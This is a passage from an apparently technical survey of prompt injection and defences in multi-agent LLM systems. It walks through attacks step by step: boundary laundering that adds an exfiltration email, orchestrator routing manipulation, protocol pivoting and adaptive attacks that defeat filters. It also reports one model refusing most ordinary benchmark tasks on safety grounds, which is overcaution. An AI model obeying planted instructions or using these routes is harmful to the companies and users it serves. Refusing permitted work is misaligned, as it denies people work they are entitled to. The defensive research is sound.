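Unit 42 reported this to Amazon in November 2025. Amazon replied that the automatic permissions "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

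### Patches, settings and warnings

The cases differ in what the vendor changed and what it left to its customers:

| Case | Main target | STRIDE categories | Vendor's response | What customers need to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Shared state | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Patches | Install the new versions |
| ServiceNow | Routing | Information disclosure, tampering, elevation of privilege | Clearer documentation | Separate agents and require approvals |
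| Google's ADK repository | Routing | Spoofing, repudiation, elevation of privilege | Removed the workflows | Check their own repositories for similar rules |
| Session smuggling | Orchestrator prompt | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege | None needed for the protocol | Confirm important actions outside the chat |
| Bedrock | Orchestrator prompt and routing | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege | Advice to use the guardrail | Turn it on |
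| AgentCore toolkit | Shared state and routing | Information disclosure, tampering, elevation of privilege | Warning in the documentation | Write narrower permissions |

Elevation of privilege appears in every row. In most cases, an agent acted as a confused deputy, but the LangGraph attacks gave the attacker control of the server.

Customers can deal with a problem more easily when the fix is a patch than when they have to change a setting. Many companies use scanners that compare their installed software with public lists of flaws, which could warn them about an old version of LangGraph. No version of ServiceNow's software is faulty, so a scanner wouldn't warn a customer about two agents in the same team, and somebody has to know about the risk and look for it.

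The vendors' replies are partly reasonable. ServiceNow can't know which of a customer's agents ought to work together, and broad permissions make a first test on AgentCore simpler. But customers are likely to keep defaults they have never noticed, and AppOmni reports that many don't realise their agents share a team. Keeping agents separate until the customer chooses to connect them would be safer, though somewhat less convenient.

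Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, reports on Syed Anas Mohiuddin's work on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Google's MCP Toolbox had a flaw, CVE-2026-14540, that let an attacker redirect the Toolbox's requests to a company's internal addresses. Google rated the flaw's severity 8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0.

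Mohiuddin also describes a broader problem called protocol pivoting, in which an attacker enters through one protocol, such as a channel between agents, and exploits the agents' trust in one another to reach tools behind another protocol. Updating the toolbox closes the redirect, but an agent that trusts every message from another agent would still pass on a harmful request. The MCP standard offers limited help because it sets no binding security requirements, as Syed (2026) notes in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*.

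### Evidence about real attackers

These reports show that an attacker could follow a particular path through a real product, protocol or sample application, and they are more convincing evidence of this than a laboratory model, especially when the vendor agrees. But AppOmni and Unit 42 describe successful attacks without giving success rates, so their reports can't show how reliable the attacks are. They also can't show how many companies use the vulnerable settings or what an attack would cost them.

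Incident databases can make researchers' demonstrations look like real attacks. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes the Google case. Lisichkin calls it the first practical case of its kind in a production environment, meaning that the vulnerable agents were in everyday use. The people who exploited them, however, were researchers. MIT's AI Agent Index, by contrast, labels the ServiceNow report "risk research, not an incident report". Anyone counting database entries to measure attacks would need to check whether each one records a real attack.

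Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a malicious agent card on the public internet. Its publisher was apparently trying to influence real orchestrators, but nobody has shown that the attempt succeeded.

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 wrote in October 2025 that it had not observed session smuggling outside its own tests. The statement is credible because the company sells products to detect such threats and would have little reason to hide real cases. But the company can observe only some systems, and the statement is now more than a year old.

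In the public records for LangGraph, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation of the search flaw on 11 December 2025 (MITRE's *CVE-2025-67644*) or of the msgpack flaw on 6 March 2026. Each assessment came only a day after the flaw became public, and both came before June 2026, when Porat published a detailed account of how to combine the two flaws.

CIRCL's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) includes a statistical model's estimate of the probability that someone will try to exploit the JSON flaw within the next 30 days. On 3 June 2026 the estimate was about 1.3%, which was higher than the model's estimates for roughly 80% of known flaws. It is low partly because attackers never use most published flaws. The estimate covers attempts anywhere in the world, so a company running an old version of LangGraph can't use it to work out how likely an attack on its own system is, or whether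 one has already happened.

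## Trials of layered controls on messages, tools and state

A company can limit the damage from a misled model by adding controls to the harness, where text in a prompt cannot switch them off. These controls protect an existing system, whereas designs such as multi-CaMeL rebuild the system to keep untrusted data out of the plan. Each control blocks a different kind of attack, so a company needs several. In the most direct trial on a system with an orchestrator, four controls together cut the attack success rate from about 31% to between 3% and 4%. But the attackers did not adapt to the controls, and some of the figures conflict with one another.

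### Nine controls and the threats they answer

| Control | How it works | STRIDE threat | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages with provenance | The harness adds a code that proves the sender, and a record of the message's sources | Spoofing, tampering | A false report signed by the right agent |
| Checks on format and content | Code rejects unexpected fields and overlong text, and a classifier looks for instructions | Tampering | A false value in a permitted field |
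| Tool permissions outside the model | A gateway refuses any tool that isn't on the agent's list | Elevation of privilege | Misuse of a permitted tool |
| Write rights per state field | The harness refuses a change from the wrong agent | Tampering, elevation of privilege | A false value from the right agent |
| Versioned checkpoints with rollback | The harness saves numbered copies of the state and can return to one | Tampering | A payment the system has already sent |
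| Tamper-evident logs | Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it | Repudiation, tampering | An entry that was false from the start |
| Step and spending limits | Code stops the run at a fixed count or sum | Denial of service | Thefts below the limit |
| Human approval | A person must agree before a sensitive action | Elevation of privilege | A request that misleads or hurries the person |
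| Monitoring of message patterns | A separate program compares messages with the expected workflow | Spoofing, elevation of privilege | An attack that follows the normal route |

The harness signs a message by combining it with the sender's secret key to produce a code, which the receiver checks with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the message changes after signing. The provenance record lists the agent that wrote the message, the task and any earlier contributors, so a receiver could see that the document reader's report came from a vendor's attachment.

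Tamper-evident logs use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes:

```
fingerprint(n) = hash(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))
```

An intruder who edits one entry has to recalculate every later fingerprint. The company can detect this if it keeps a recent fingerprint on a system the intruder can't reach.

Microsoft's governance toolkit includes signed identities, hash-chained logs, rate limits and approvals, but its threat model gives no trial results. No published trials appear to measure how well per-field write permissions, tamper-evident logs, step limits or human approval protect an orchestrator. Ordinary software tests can show much of how well the first three work, because they can check whether the code rejects a forbidden change. Human approval needs an experiment, since people sometimes approve harmful requests. Microsoft lists unsafe decisions under time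 pressure among the remaining risks.

### Fourteen attacks on six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy attacked a system that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator directed five agents, which retrieved company filings, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked them against regulations and wrote the output. Every agent had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. The attacker could control content that an agent processed, but not the agents themselves.

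The researchers prepared 50 attack texts for each of 14 attack vectors, or routes into the system. They wrote the first examples by hand, varied them with templates, and revised the ones that failed against the standing instructions. They then ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the three. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

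| Category | Success rate of each attack | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection by the user | Overriding instructions 22%, impersonating the system 18%, redefining the task 16% | 19% |
| Injection through tool outputs | Poisoned documents 48%, responses from outside services 44%, poisoned tool descriptions 42%, altered output formats 38% | 43% |
| Injection between agents | Instructions in a report 36%, imitation of system messages 34%, overlong messages 28%, redirected delegation 26% | 31% |
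| Manipulation of the orchestrator | Routing 32%, combining results 28%, stopping 24% | 28% |

In the routing attack, injected text makes the orchestrator send work to an unsuitable agent. For example, a task that needs regulatory checks might go to the code agent, which doesn't perform them. The 32% success rate comes from 16 successes in 50 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 21% to 46%. The rates also come from the worst of three models, so they are higher than a typical system would have shown.

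Paul and Nandy call the orchestrator the most vulnerable agent because eight of the 14 attacks targeted it. Their table lists nine attacks that targeted it and two more that could target any agent. The conclusion still holds, but it reflects their choice of attacks as well as how easily the orchestrator was misled.

### What each defence changed

Paul and Nandy tested four defences, first separately and then together. They signed messages and recorded their provenance, checked every message for structure, instructions and length, restricted each agent to its own tools, and compared the flow of messages with the expected workflow.

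| Defence | Direct injection | Tool outputs | Between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Format and content checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Monitoring helped most against manipulation of the orchestrator. The results with defences in place are given only for whole categories, so the 32% for routing can't be compared with a defended figure. Tool permissions stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. But an agent can pass on a false result without using a forbidden tool, and attacks between agents still succeeded 31% of the time.

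Signing added 3 milliseconds to each message and the checks added 12. A workflow with 15 messages therefore took 225 milliseconds longer, an increase of 4.7%. False alarms could cost more than the delay, because the classifier that looks for instructions had a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 15-message workflow is

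```
1 − (1 − 0.023)^15 ≈ 0.29
```

or about 29%. A company would have to decide whether each alarm stops the work or merely alerts someone.

The paper gives the overall success rate with all four defences as 4.2%. Weighting each category by its number of attacks gives a different answer:

```
(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%
```

The same calculation on the first row of the table gives 31.2%, exactly the baseline that Paul and Nandy report, so the 4.2% is probably a mistake. That figure makes the defences look slightly worse than the table implies.

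The bottom row's figures of 4.6% and 1.2% are also inconsistent with 50 attempts per attack. With that many attempts, each attack's success rate must be a multiple of 2%, and the average of four attacks must be a multiple of 0.5%. Either the researchers used a different number of attempts for these tests or the table contains further errors.

### A valid signature on a false report

The fall from 31% to 2.8% for signed messages is surprising because a signature proves only who sent a message. If a vendor's invoice misleads the document reader, the harness will still sign the reader's false report. In TrustFork, proving a subagent's identity even increased the final harm.

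The result for overlong messages adds to the doubt. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents the other three attacks between agents, but they don't say that it prevents this one, which succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left this one alone, the average would have been

```
(0 + 0 + 0 + 28) / 4 = 7%
```

which is more than twice the 2.8% they report. Meanwhile, the checks that limit message length did not reduce attacks between agents at all. One possible explanation is that the test inserted hostile messages without valid signatures, and the receiving agents rejected them for that reason. The trial would then have measured protection against forged messages but not against a deceived subagent.

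Provenance could help with a deceived subagent if the system acts on that information. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested the simplest way to do this, a paragraph in the prompt telling the model to prefer the original task when later additions contradict it. Attack success fell from 40.7% to 25.9% across 540 trials in six scenarios. In two scenarios where the attacker invented an authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 to none. In another, where the attacker tried to extract a secret, they stayed at 18 in 45.

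A rule enforced in code is harder to bypass with persuasive text than an instruction in a prompt. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLineage, which uses signed provenance in a check before sensitive actions. *AGATE* (2026) ties each action to an authorisation that the system can use up, and traces the material in the action back to its source. Its tests on 153 attack records showed that this tracing is difficult when an agent rewrites a value or reuses legitimate content, because the text no longer identifies its origin. The document reader rewrites a value whenever it turns "$9,000.00" into a number. It would therefore be safer for the invoice harness to record the source of each field when an agent writes it than to infer it later by comparing text.

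### Attackers who adapt

Paul and Nandy refined their attacks against the standing instructions but not against the four defences, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better. They cite Maloyan and Namiot's (2026) review of 78 studies, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, which puts the success of adaptive attacks on leading defences above 85%. The review takes its success rates mainly from three sources and did not repeat any experiments, so that figure is narrower than it sounds. In its table of six detection systems, adaptive attacks succeed 78% to 93% of the time, and the rate exceeds 85% for only three systems.

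The main experiments behind the claim are in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran the attacks on twelve defences that *AutoPI* recounts. They used programs that propose an attack, score the result and revise it, and also held a competition with more than 500 people. Against one defence, which trained a model to resist injections, the attack success rate was 2% on a standard test and 96% with their adaptive attack. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

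The review misreports some of these results. It gives 89% for a filter called PIGuard, where Nasr and colleagues report 71%, and 78% for Google's Model Armor, where they report more than 90%. Their attacker received each filter's confidence score, which real attackers may not have.

The twelve defences were special prompts, extra training, filters and hidden checks. None was a signature, a tool permission or a write restriction, so the 85% is weak evidence about those controls. It is relevant to the classifier in Paul and Nandy's content checks, because adaptive attackers defeated similar filters. No single defence other than the content checks brought the success rate of attacks through tool outputs below 34%, so an attacker who got past the classifier might succeed far more often than 3.2% of the time.

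### SEAgent and the path that information takes

Ordinary tool permissions let the payment agent make a payment regardless of who persuaded it to. SEAgent, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, also checks how the request arose. It uses mandatory access control, which enforces rules that agents cannot override.

In SEAgent, the developer first labels every tool, agent and database. An outside website might be "unfiltered" and a door lock "highly sensitive". As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has travelled. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with its policies, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One policy addresses the confused deputy problem by blocking any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, however many trusted agents lie in between.

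SEAgent reduced the success rate of injection attacks from 39.1% to zero on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. It also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, where between 7% and 80% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on their type. It wrongly blocked only two ordinary single-agent tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia.

These results depend on correct labels. The evidence for systems with several agents is more limited. It consists of a case study in which a malicious search agent tells a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocks the request. The researchers also measured how well a multi-agent system performed ordinary work, but they turned the policies off because the tools were simulated, so the test doesn't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate work between agents.

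The invoice system would probably have many false alarms, because another of SEAgent's policies blocks sensitive actions that follow from unfiltered outside content, and every legitimate payment follows from a vendor's document. Changing the policy to require the user's approval instead would send every invoice to a manager. The company would need an exception for payments that have a separate approval record, and the protection would then depend mainly on that record.

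### Monitoring with SentinelAgent

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar graph but relies on language models to judge whether activity looks suspicious. It examines individual agents and tools, the messages between them, and whole paths that resemble known attacks, and it can raise an alert or intervene. Paul and Nandy based their monitoring on this approach.

He and colleagues tried it on an email assistant and on Magentic-One. It detected two attacks on the email assistant and, on Magentic-One, one attack that hid malicious code in a request for a summary. They don't report detection or false alarm rates, so these cases show only that the method can work. Paul and Nandy report catching 84% of attacks on the orchestrator, which is more informative, though the figure comes from fixed attacks on one system.

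Both attacks on the email assistant followed the same path as its normal automatic replies, so SentinelAgent had to examine the messages and tool calls to distinguish the attacks from those replies. The last step of the "approved" attack on the invoice system also looks normal, because the payment agent routinely acts on a true flag. A monitor could still detect that no ledger report had arrived first.

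### Trials that protect stored state

*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls in one system. Its memory keeps old entries when new ones are added, and records each entry's source, author, time and hash. Permissions expire after a set time or number of calls. If the system confirms an attack, it returns to the last checkpoint and withdraws the most dangerous tools, then restores those tools gradually after a run of safe actions. The checkpoint includes the memory, so returning to it removes any false entries added since.

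The researchers used 200 tasks from a safety benchmark and five kinds of attack, including false conversation history. Their multi-agent version pairs one agent with a critic, which is simpler than an orchestrator with subagents. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode, that version produced these results:

| Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed safely |
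|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 86.5% | 48.1% |
| Safety policy in the prompt | 29.2% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| SafeHarness | 20.2% | 77.9% | 59.4% |

SafeHarness stopped the most attacks but completed the fewest tasks. Lin and colleagues say it completed fewer because it blocked unsafe actions. However, a safety policy in the prompt produced about as many safe completions, so SafeHarness probably blocked some legitimate work too. The company would have to decide whether to accept more unfinished invoices in exchange for fewer successful attacks.

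False memories remained hard to defend against. A version of the system that learned and stored new skills still behaved unsafely in 56% of tasks with a planted conversation history. A hash can show that someone changed an entry after the system saved it, but not that the entry was false when it arrived. SafeHarness also trusts messages between agents more than tool outputs by default. A vendor's text could therefore gain trust when the document reader repeats it, which is the same laundering that Triedman and colleagues described.

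A broad filter meant to protect state can also remove information the task needs. *StateFence* (2026) tested agents that investigate security incidents and have to report evidence of an attack. On a Claude model, a broad filter cut task success from 98% to 58% because it removed the evidence. A more selective version kept success at 98%, the same as the unprotected model. This comparison shows that the selective filter did not reduce task success, but it does not show whether the filter prevented attacks.

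Adding provenance to every write uses extra storage and causes delay. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with persistent memory, reports that no benchmark yet measures this overhead.

### When rollback pays an invoice twice

Rollback can also create a new vulnerability, because restoring the company's records doesn't reverse a bank transfer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, demonstrated this with an invoice workflow in LangGraph:

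1. A user approves the invoice, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint.
2. The next step sends the payment and then requests a receipt from a remote service that the attacker controls.
3. The service deliberately returns an error. The step never finishes, so LangGraph doesn't save a record of the payment.
4. The system recovers from the checkpoint, where the invoice is approved but unpaid, and pays again.

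The attacker didn't alter the checkpoint, the approval or the payment service. Recording the payment before sending it doesn't solve the problem, because a failure in between leaves a record of a payment that never happened. The researchers tested both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. These figures don't show how often a failure happens at that point.

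The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise and ignore a repeated request. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that a language model may write a slightly different request after recovery, which the service treats as new. Ordinary code should therefore create the key from the invoice and its approval, save it before the first attempt and reuse it on every retry. Zheng and colleagues also propose a lasting record of irreversible actions, which the system checks whenever it restores a checkpoint.

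### Priorities for the invoice system

The company should start with controls that protect the payment itself and don't depend on a model's judgement:

1. Put a check inside the payment tool. Only the payment agent should hold a credential for the tool, which should pay only if a separate store contains an unused approval for that invoice, recipient and amount. This comes first because it covers both high-priority attacks in the threat table, the false report and the direct change to the database. An intruder who faked a ledger match could still obtain a payment of up to $5,000. The tool should also use an idempotency key.
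2. Add the write rights from the repaired merge step. They take little code, stop the "approved" attack earlier and protect the ledger result as well as the flag.
3. Require a manager's approval for large payments and for any change of bank account. The manager should see the original invoice, not just the orchestrator's summary. Maloyan and Namiot suggest four levels for coding assistants: silent, logged, confirmed and blocked. In the invoice system, reading a document could be silent, and changing the payment policy could be blocked for every agent. Keeping requests rare reduces approval fatigue.
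4. Limit retries per invoice and the total that each vendor can receive without a manager. Otherwise a vendor could send 20 invoices for $4,900 and collect $98,000, if the ledger agent found a match for each.
5. Keep a tamper-evident log, then add checkpoints. Neither stops a payment, but the log helps the company decide which checkpoint it can trust.
6. Monitor the order of steps. The correct order is known in advance, so a coded rule can raise an alert when a payment has no ledger report. A language model isn't needed for this.
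7. Sign messages between agents. This is a low priority while all four processes share one server that outsiders can't reach. It would become much more important if an outside supplier ran the ledger agent.
8. Add a classifier that looks for instructions in invoices. It could catch careless attacks, but adaptive attackers have beaten similar filters, and at a 2.3% false positive rate it would wrongly flag about 23 of every 1,000 honest invoices. The company should send flagged invoices to a person rather than reject them.

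## Defences that keep untrusted data out of the plan

Attackers who adapt can usually word an injected instruction so that a classifier misses it. Another kind of defence lets hostile text into the system without trying to detect it, but keeps it away from the model that chooses which tools to call. In a single agent, this stops an attacker from adding an action to the plan, however persuasive the text. In October, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that the protection fails when protected agents write instructions for one another, as an orchestrator does, and proposed a repair. The repaired design could still pay the "approved" invoice unless the company also added a rule about payments.

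### From two models to CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes work between them and stores the results under names such as $VAR1. To summarise an email, the privileged model outputs instructions to fetch the email, summarise it and display the summary. These instructions refer to the email as $VAR1 and the summary as $VAR2, so the privileged model never receives the text of either.

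The quarantined model may still follow an instruction in the email, but it can only write a bad summary. Willison allowed one exception to the separation, in which the controller can pass on an answer from a fixed list of categories because such an answer cannot contain an instruction. He also warned developers about feeding one model's output into another model's prompt, since the output may contain the injection.

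*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap in the pattern with an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. Every step of the plan still runs as intended, but the document goes to the attacker.

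Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses this gap. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before the system fetches any data. A request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about a meeting might become:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to = address, body = "Our meeting is tomorrow")
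```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. It treats the address as untrusted because it came from the email. A security policy can then let the last line run automatically for known recipients and require the user's approval for any others. Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and frequent requests could lead to approval fatigue.

CaMeL uses information-flow control, in which software labels data and checks the labels before sensitive actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. When values are combined, the result is untrusted if any of them is untrusted and secret if any of them is secret.

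### Control-flow integrity

Peters-Gill and colleagues study systems in which agents call other agents as tools. They describe such a system as

```
M = (A, H, T)
```

where *A* is the set of agents, *T* is the set of tools, and *H* is a tree showing which agent can call which. The user deals only with the agent at the top. Every other agent treats the agent that calls it as its user. An orchestrator with three subagents is a small tree of this kind.

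A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order for any results the tools might return. A system has control-flow integrity if it always follows a control-flow plan that depends only on trusted information. In symbols:

```
plan = P(u, e)
for every d:  calls(plan, d) is a path in plan
```

Here *u* is the user's instruction, *e* is other trusted information such as tool descriptions, and *d* is the untrusted data. The plan doesn't depend on *d*, so an attacker who controls *d* can't add a path, but may be able to influence which existing path the system takes.

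CaMeL gives a single agent this property. Its security policies add further protection by restricting the data that can go into each call. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off in their experiments because they wanted to study control-flow integrity by itself, and any choice of policies would have affected the results.

### A database entry that adds an outgoing email

To test whether the property survives delegation, the researchers built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. Each ran its own copy of CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address. The attack ran as follows:

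1. The orchestrator's privileged model writes a program that gets the data from the database agent, has the quarantined model summarise it, and asks the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent's privileged model writes a program with one query. The result goes into a variable, so this model never reads the planted instruction.
3. The result reaches the orchestrator's program, again as a variable. The quarantined model summarises it, and the planted instruction survives.
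4. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
5. The notification agent treats the whole sentence as a request from its user. Its privileged model reads the planted instruction and writes a program with two actions, a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. The notification agent also followed its plan, but an attacker had helped write the instruction that the plan was based on. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. The result is the control-flow hijacking that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated.

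Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks. The attack in *OMNI-LEAK* failed in all five trials because it requires the database agent to open a private table that isn't in the agent's plan.

### Why the property does not carry over

The example shows that one system can fail. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

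The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough for ordinary delegation. This expressivity assumption has two parts, and a subagent counts as a tool in both:

- For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, which may be the same tool twice, some instruction makes the agent call one with a given input and then call the other with an input that depends on the result.

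Let X be the agent whose tool returns untrusted data. Since the agents form a tree with more than one member, X has a subagent or a parent.

Suppose X has a subagent, Y. By the second part of the assumption, some instruction makes X call its tool and then give Y an instruction that depends on the result, so Y's plan depends on untrusted data.

Suppose instead that X has a parent. By the first part, some instruction makes X call its tool and return the result to the parent. By the second part, a request can make the parent call X with that instruction and then call X again with an instruction that depends on the result. X's plan for the second call therefore depends on untrusted data.

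The parent's case would be easy to overlook in the invoice system because the document reader has no subagents to pass an injection to. But suppose the document reader reports "$3,200, see the note on page 2", and the orchestrator includes that report when asking it to check the note. The document reader would then receive the vendor's words as part of an instruction from its own user.

The claim is about what can happen for some request. It doesn't imply that every request is dangerous, or that a model will obey every planted instruction it reads. A company could avoid the problem by limiting its orchestrator to fixed instructions, which would make the second part of the assumption false.

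Similar failures occur when developers connect different agent protocols. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines eight combinations, including MCP with A2A, and finds counterexamples to 30 of 43 security requirements at the boundaries between protocols. Most of these requirements were chosen to represent known risks there, so the result does not estimate how often real connections fail.

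### Multi-CaMeL's two channels

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed repair, gives each call to a subagent one channel for instructions and another for data. Here is the last step of the job-applicant program in both designs, slightly simplified:

```
CaMeL in each agent:
    notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie: " + summary)

Multi-CaMeL:
    notification_agent(
        message   = "Send the attached summary to Julie on Slack",
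        variables = { "summary": summary })
```

The notification agent's privileged model reads only the message. It can write a program that retrieves the summary by name and sends it to Julie, but it never sees the summary's contents. The planted instruction would therefore reach Julie as a strange sentence in a Slack message, and no email would go to the attacker.

The privileged models have instructions to put anything derived from a tool into the variables, but the guarantee doesn't rely on their obedience. The interpreter enforces two rules:

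- A message to a subagent must not depend on any tool's output.
- Values passed as variables keep their provenance and permissions when they reach the subagent.

The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity. The orchestrator's plan depends only on trusted information. Its messages contain no tool output, so each subagent's plan also depends only on trusted information, and so do the plans of any agents further down. Replacing every call to a subagent with that subagent's plan produces one plan for the whole system, which untrusted data cannot change. This is consistent with the general claim because the interpreter makes the second part of the expressivity assumption false for instructions. The second rule matters when a company adds security policies, since a subagent can't check where a value came from if the label has been lost.

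The argument assumes that the interpreter notices every dependency, and the current one may not. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a flaw in CaMeL's tracking that multi-CaMeL inherits. It works roughly like this:

```
rich = true
tmp  = true
if balance > threshold:  tmp = false
if tmp:                  rich = false
```

At the end, "rich" is true exactly when the balance is above the threshold, so it reveals something secret. But when the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in the last line, and CaMeL's interpreter never labels "rich" as secret. The same gap could let untrusted data affect a message that the interpreter treats as clean. An attack is harder because the attacker can't write this code into the plan, and the privileged model would have to produce something similar on its own. But so far the guarantee holds only for the design, not for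 every program the software might run.

### MultiAgentDojo

To measure attack success, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to systems with an orchestrator. They divided the tools in each of its four suites among two to four subagents. The banking tools, for example, went to one agent for transactions, one for files and one for account details. Pairing every ordinary task with every attack in the same suite gives the number of tests:

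```
workspace   40 tasks × 14 attacks = 560
banking     16 tasks ×  9 attacks = 144
Slack       21 tasks ×  5 attacks = 105
travel      20 tasks ×  7 attacks = 140
total                               949
```

They ran all 949 on five models in three settings:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
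| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The middle column represents only about nine successful attacks in total, all involving boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted a website's text into its instruction to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to a third person.

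The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% probably understates the value of the second channel, because the injections come from a benchmark for single agents. An attacker who knew that agents passed text to one another could target that step, as the job-applicant attack did. The benchmark can't show whether either defence helps GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack even without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that score as general robustness, since adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model in large public tests. Multi-CaMeL's zeros are more informative because its design gives a reason to expect them, though 949 failed attacks in a row on each model are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

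### What the protection costs

The researchers measured the effect on ordinary work with MultiAgentDojo's 97 tasks, without any attacks, and with AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in industrial maintenance. In AssetOpsBench, an orchestrator directs four subagents and another language model judges the answers. One task asks which of a cooling unit's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. The researchers removed 29 tasks that needed data the benchmark didn't contain, which left 112. The table gives the share of tasks completed:

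| Model | AssetOps, no CaMeL | AssetOps, CaMeL in each agent | AssetOps, multi-CaMeL | Dojo, no CaMeL | Dojo, CaMeL in each agent | Dojo, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
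| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the drop in task completion comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional drop as modest and note that the confidence intervals for the two protected settings overlap for every model, but a real difference is still possible when intervals overlap. GPT-4.1's completion fell by a further 16 points, which is more than chance would usually produce.

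Stronger models generally lose fewer points. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points on AssetOpsBench and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost more than 37. But Fable 5, one of the two strongest models tested, lost about 20, so a company can't assume that buying a better model will keep the loss small.

Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are harder to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks on safety grounds. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% in each of the two protected settings. The 52 probably include every task it refused in at least one setting, because it completed 69.1% of all 97 tasks without CaMeL and so could not have refused 52 in that setting. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that Fable 5 may associate the benchmark with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in a real company.

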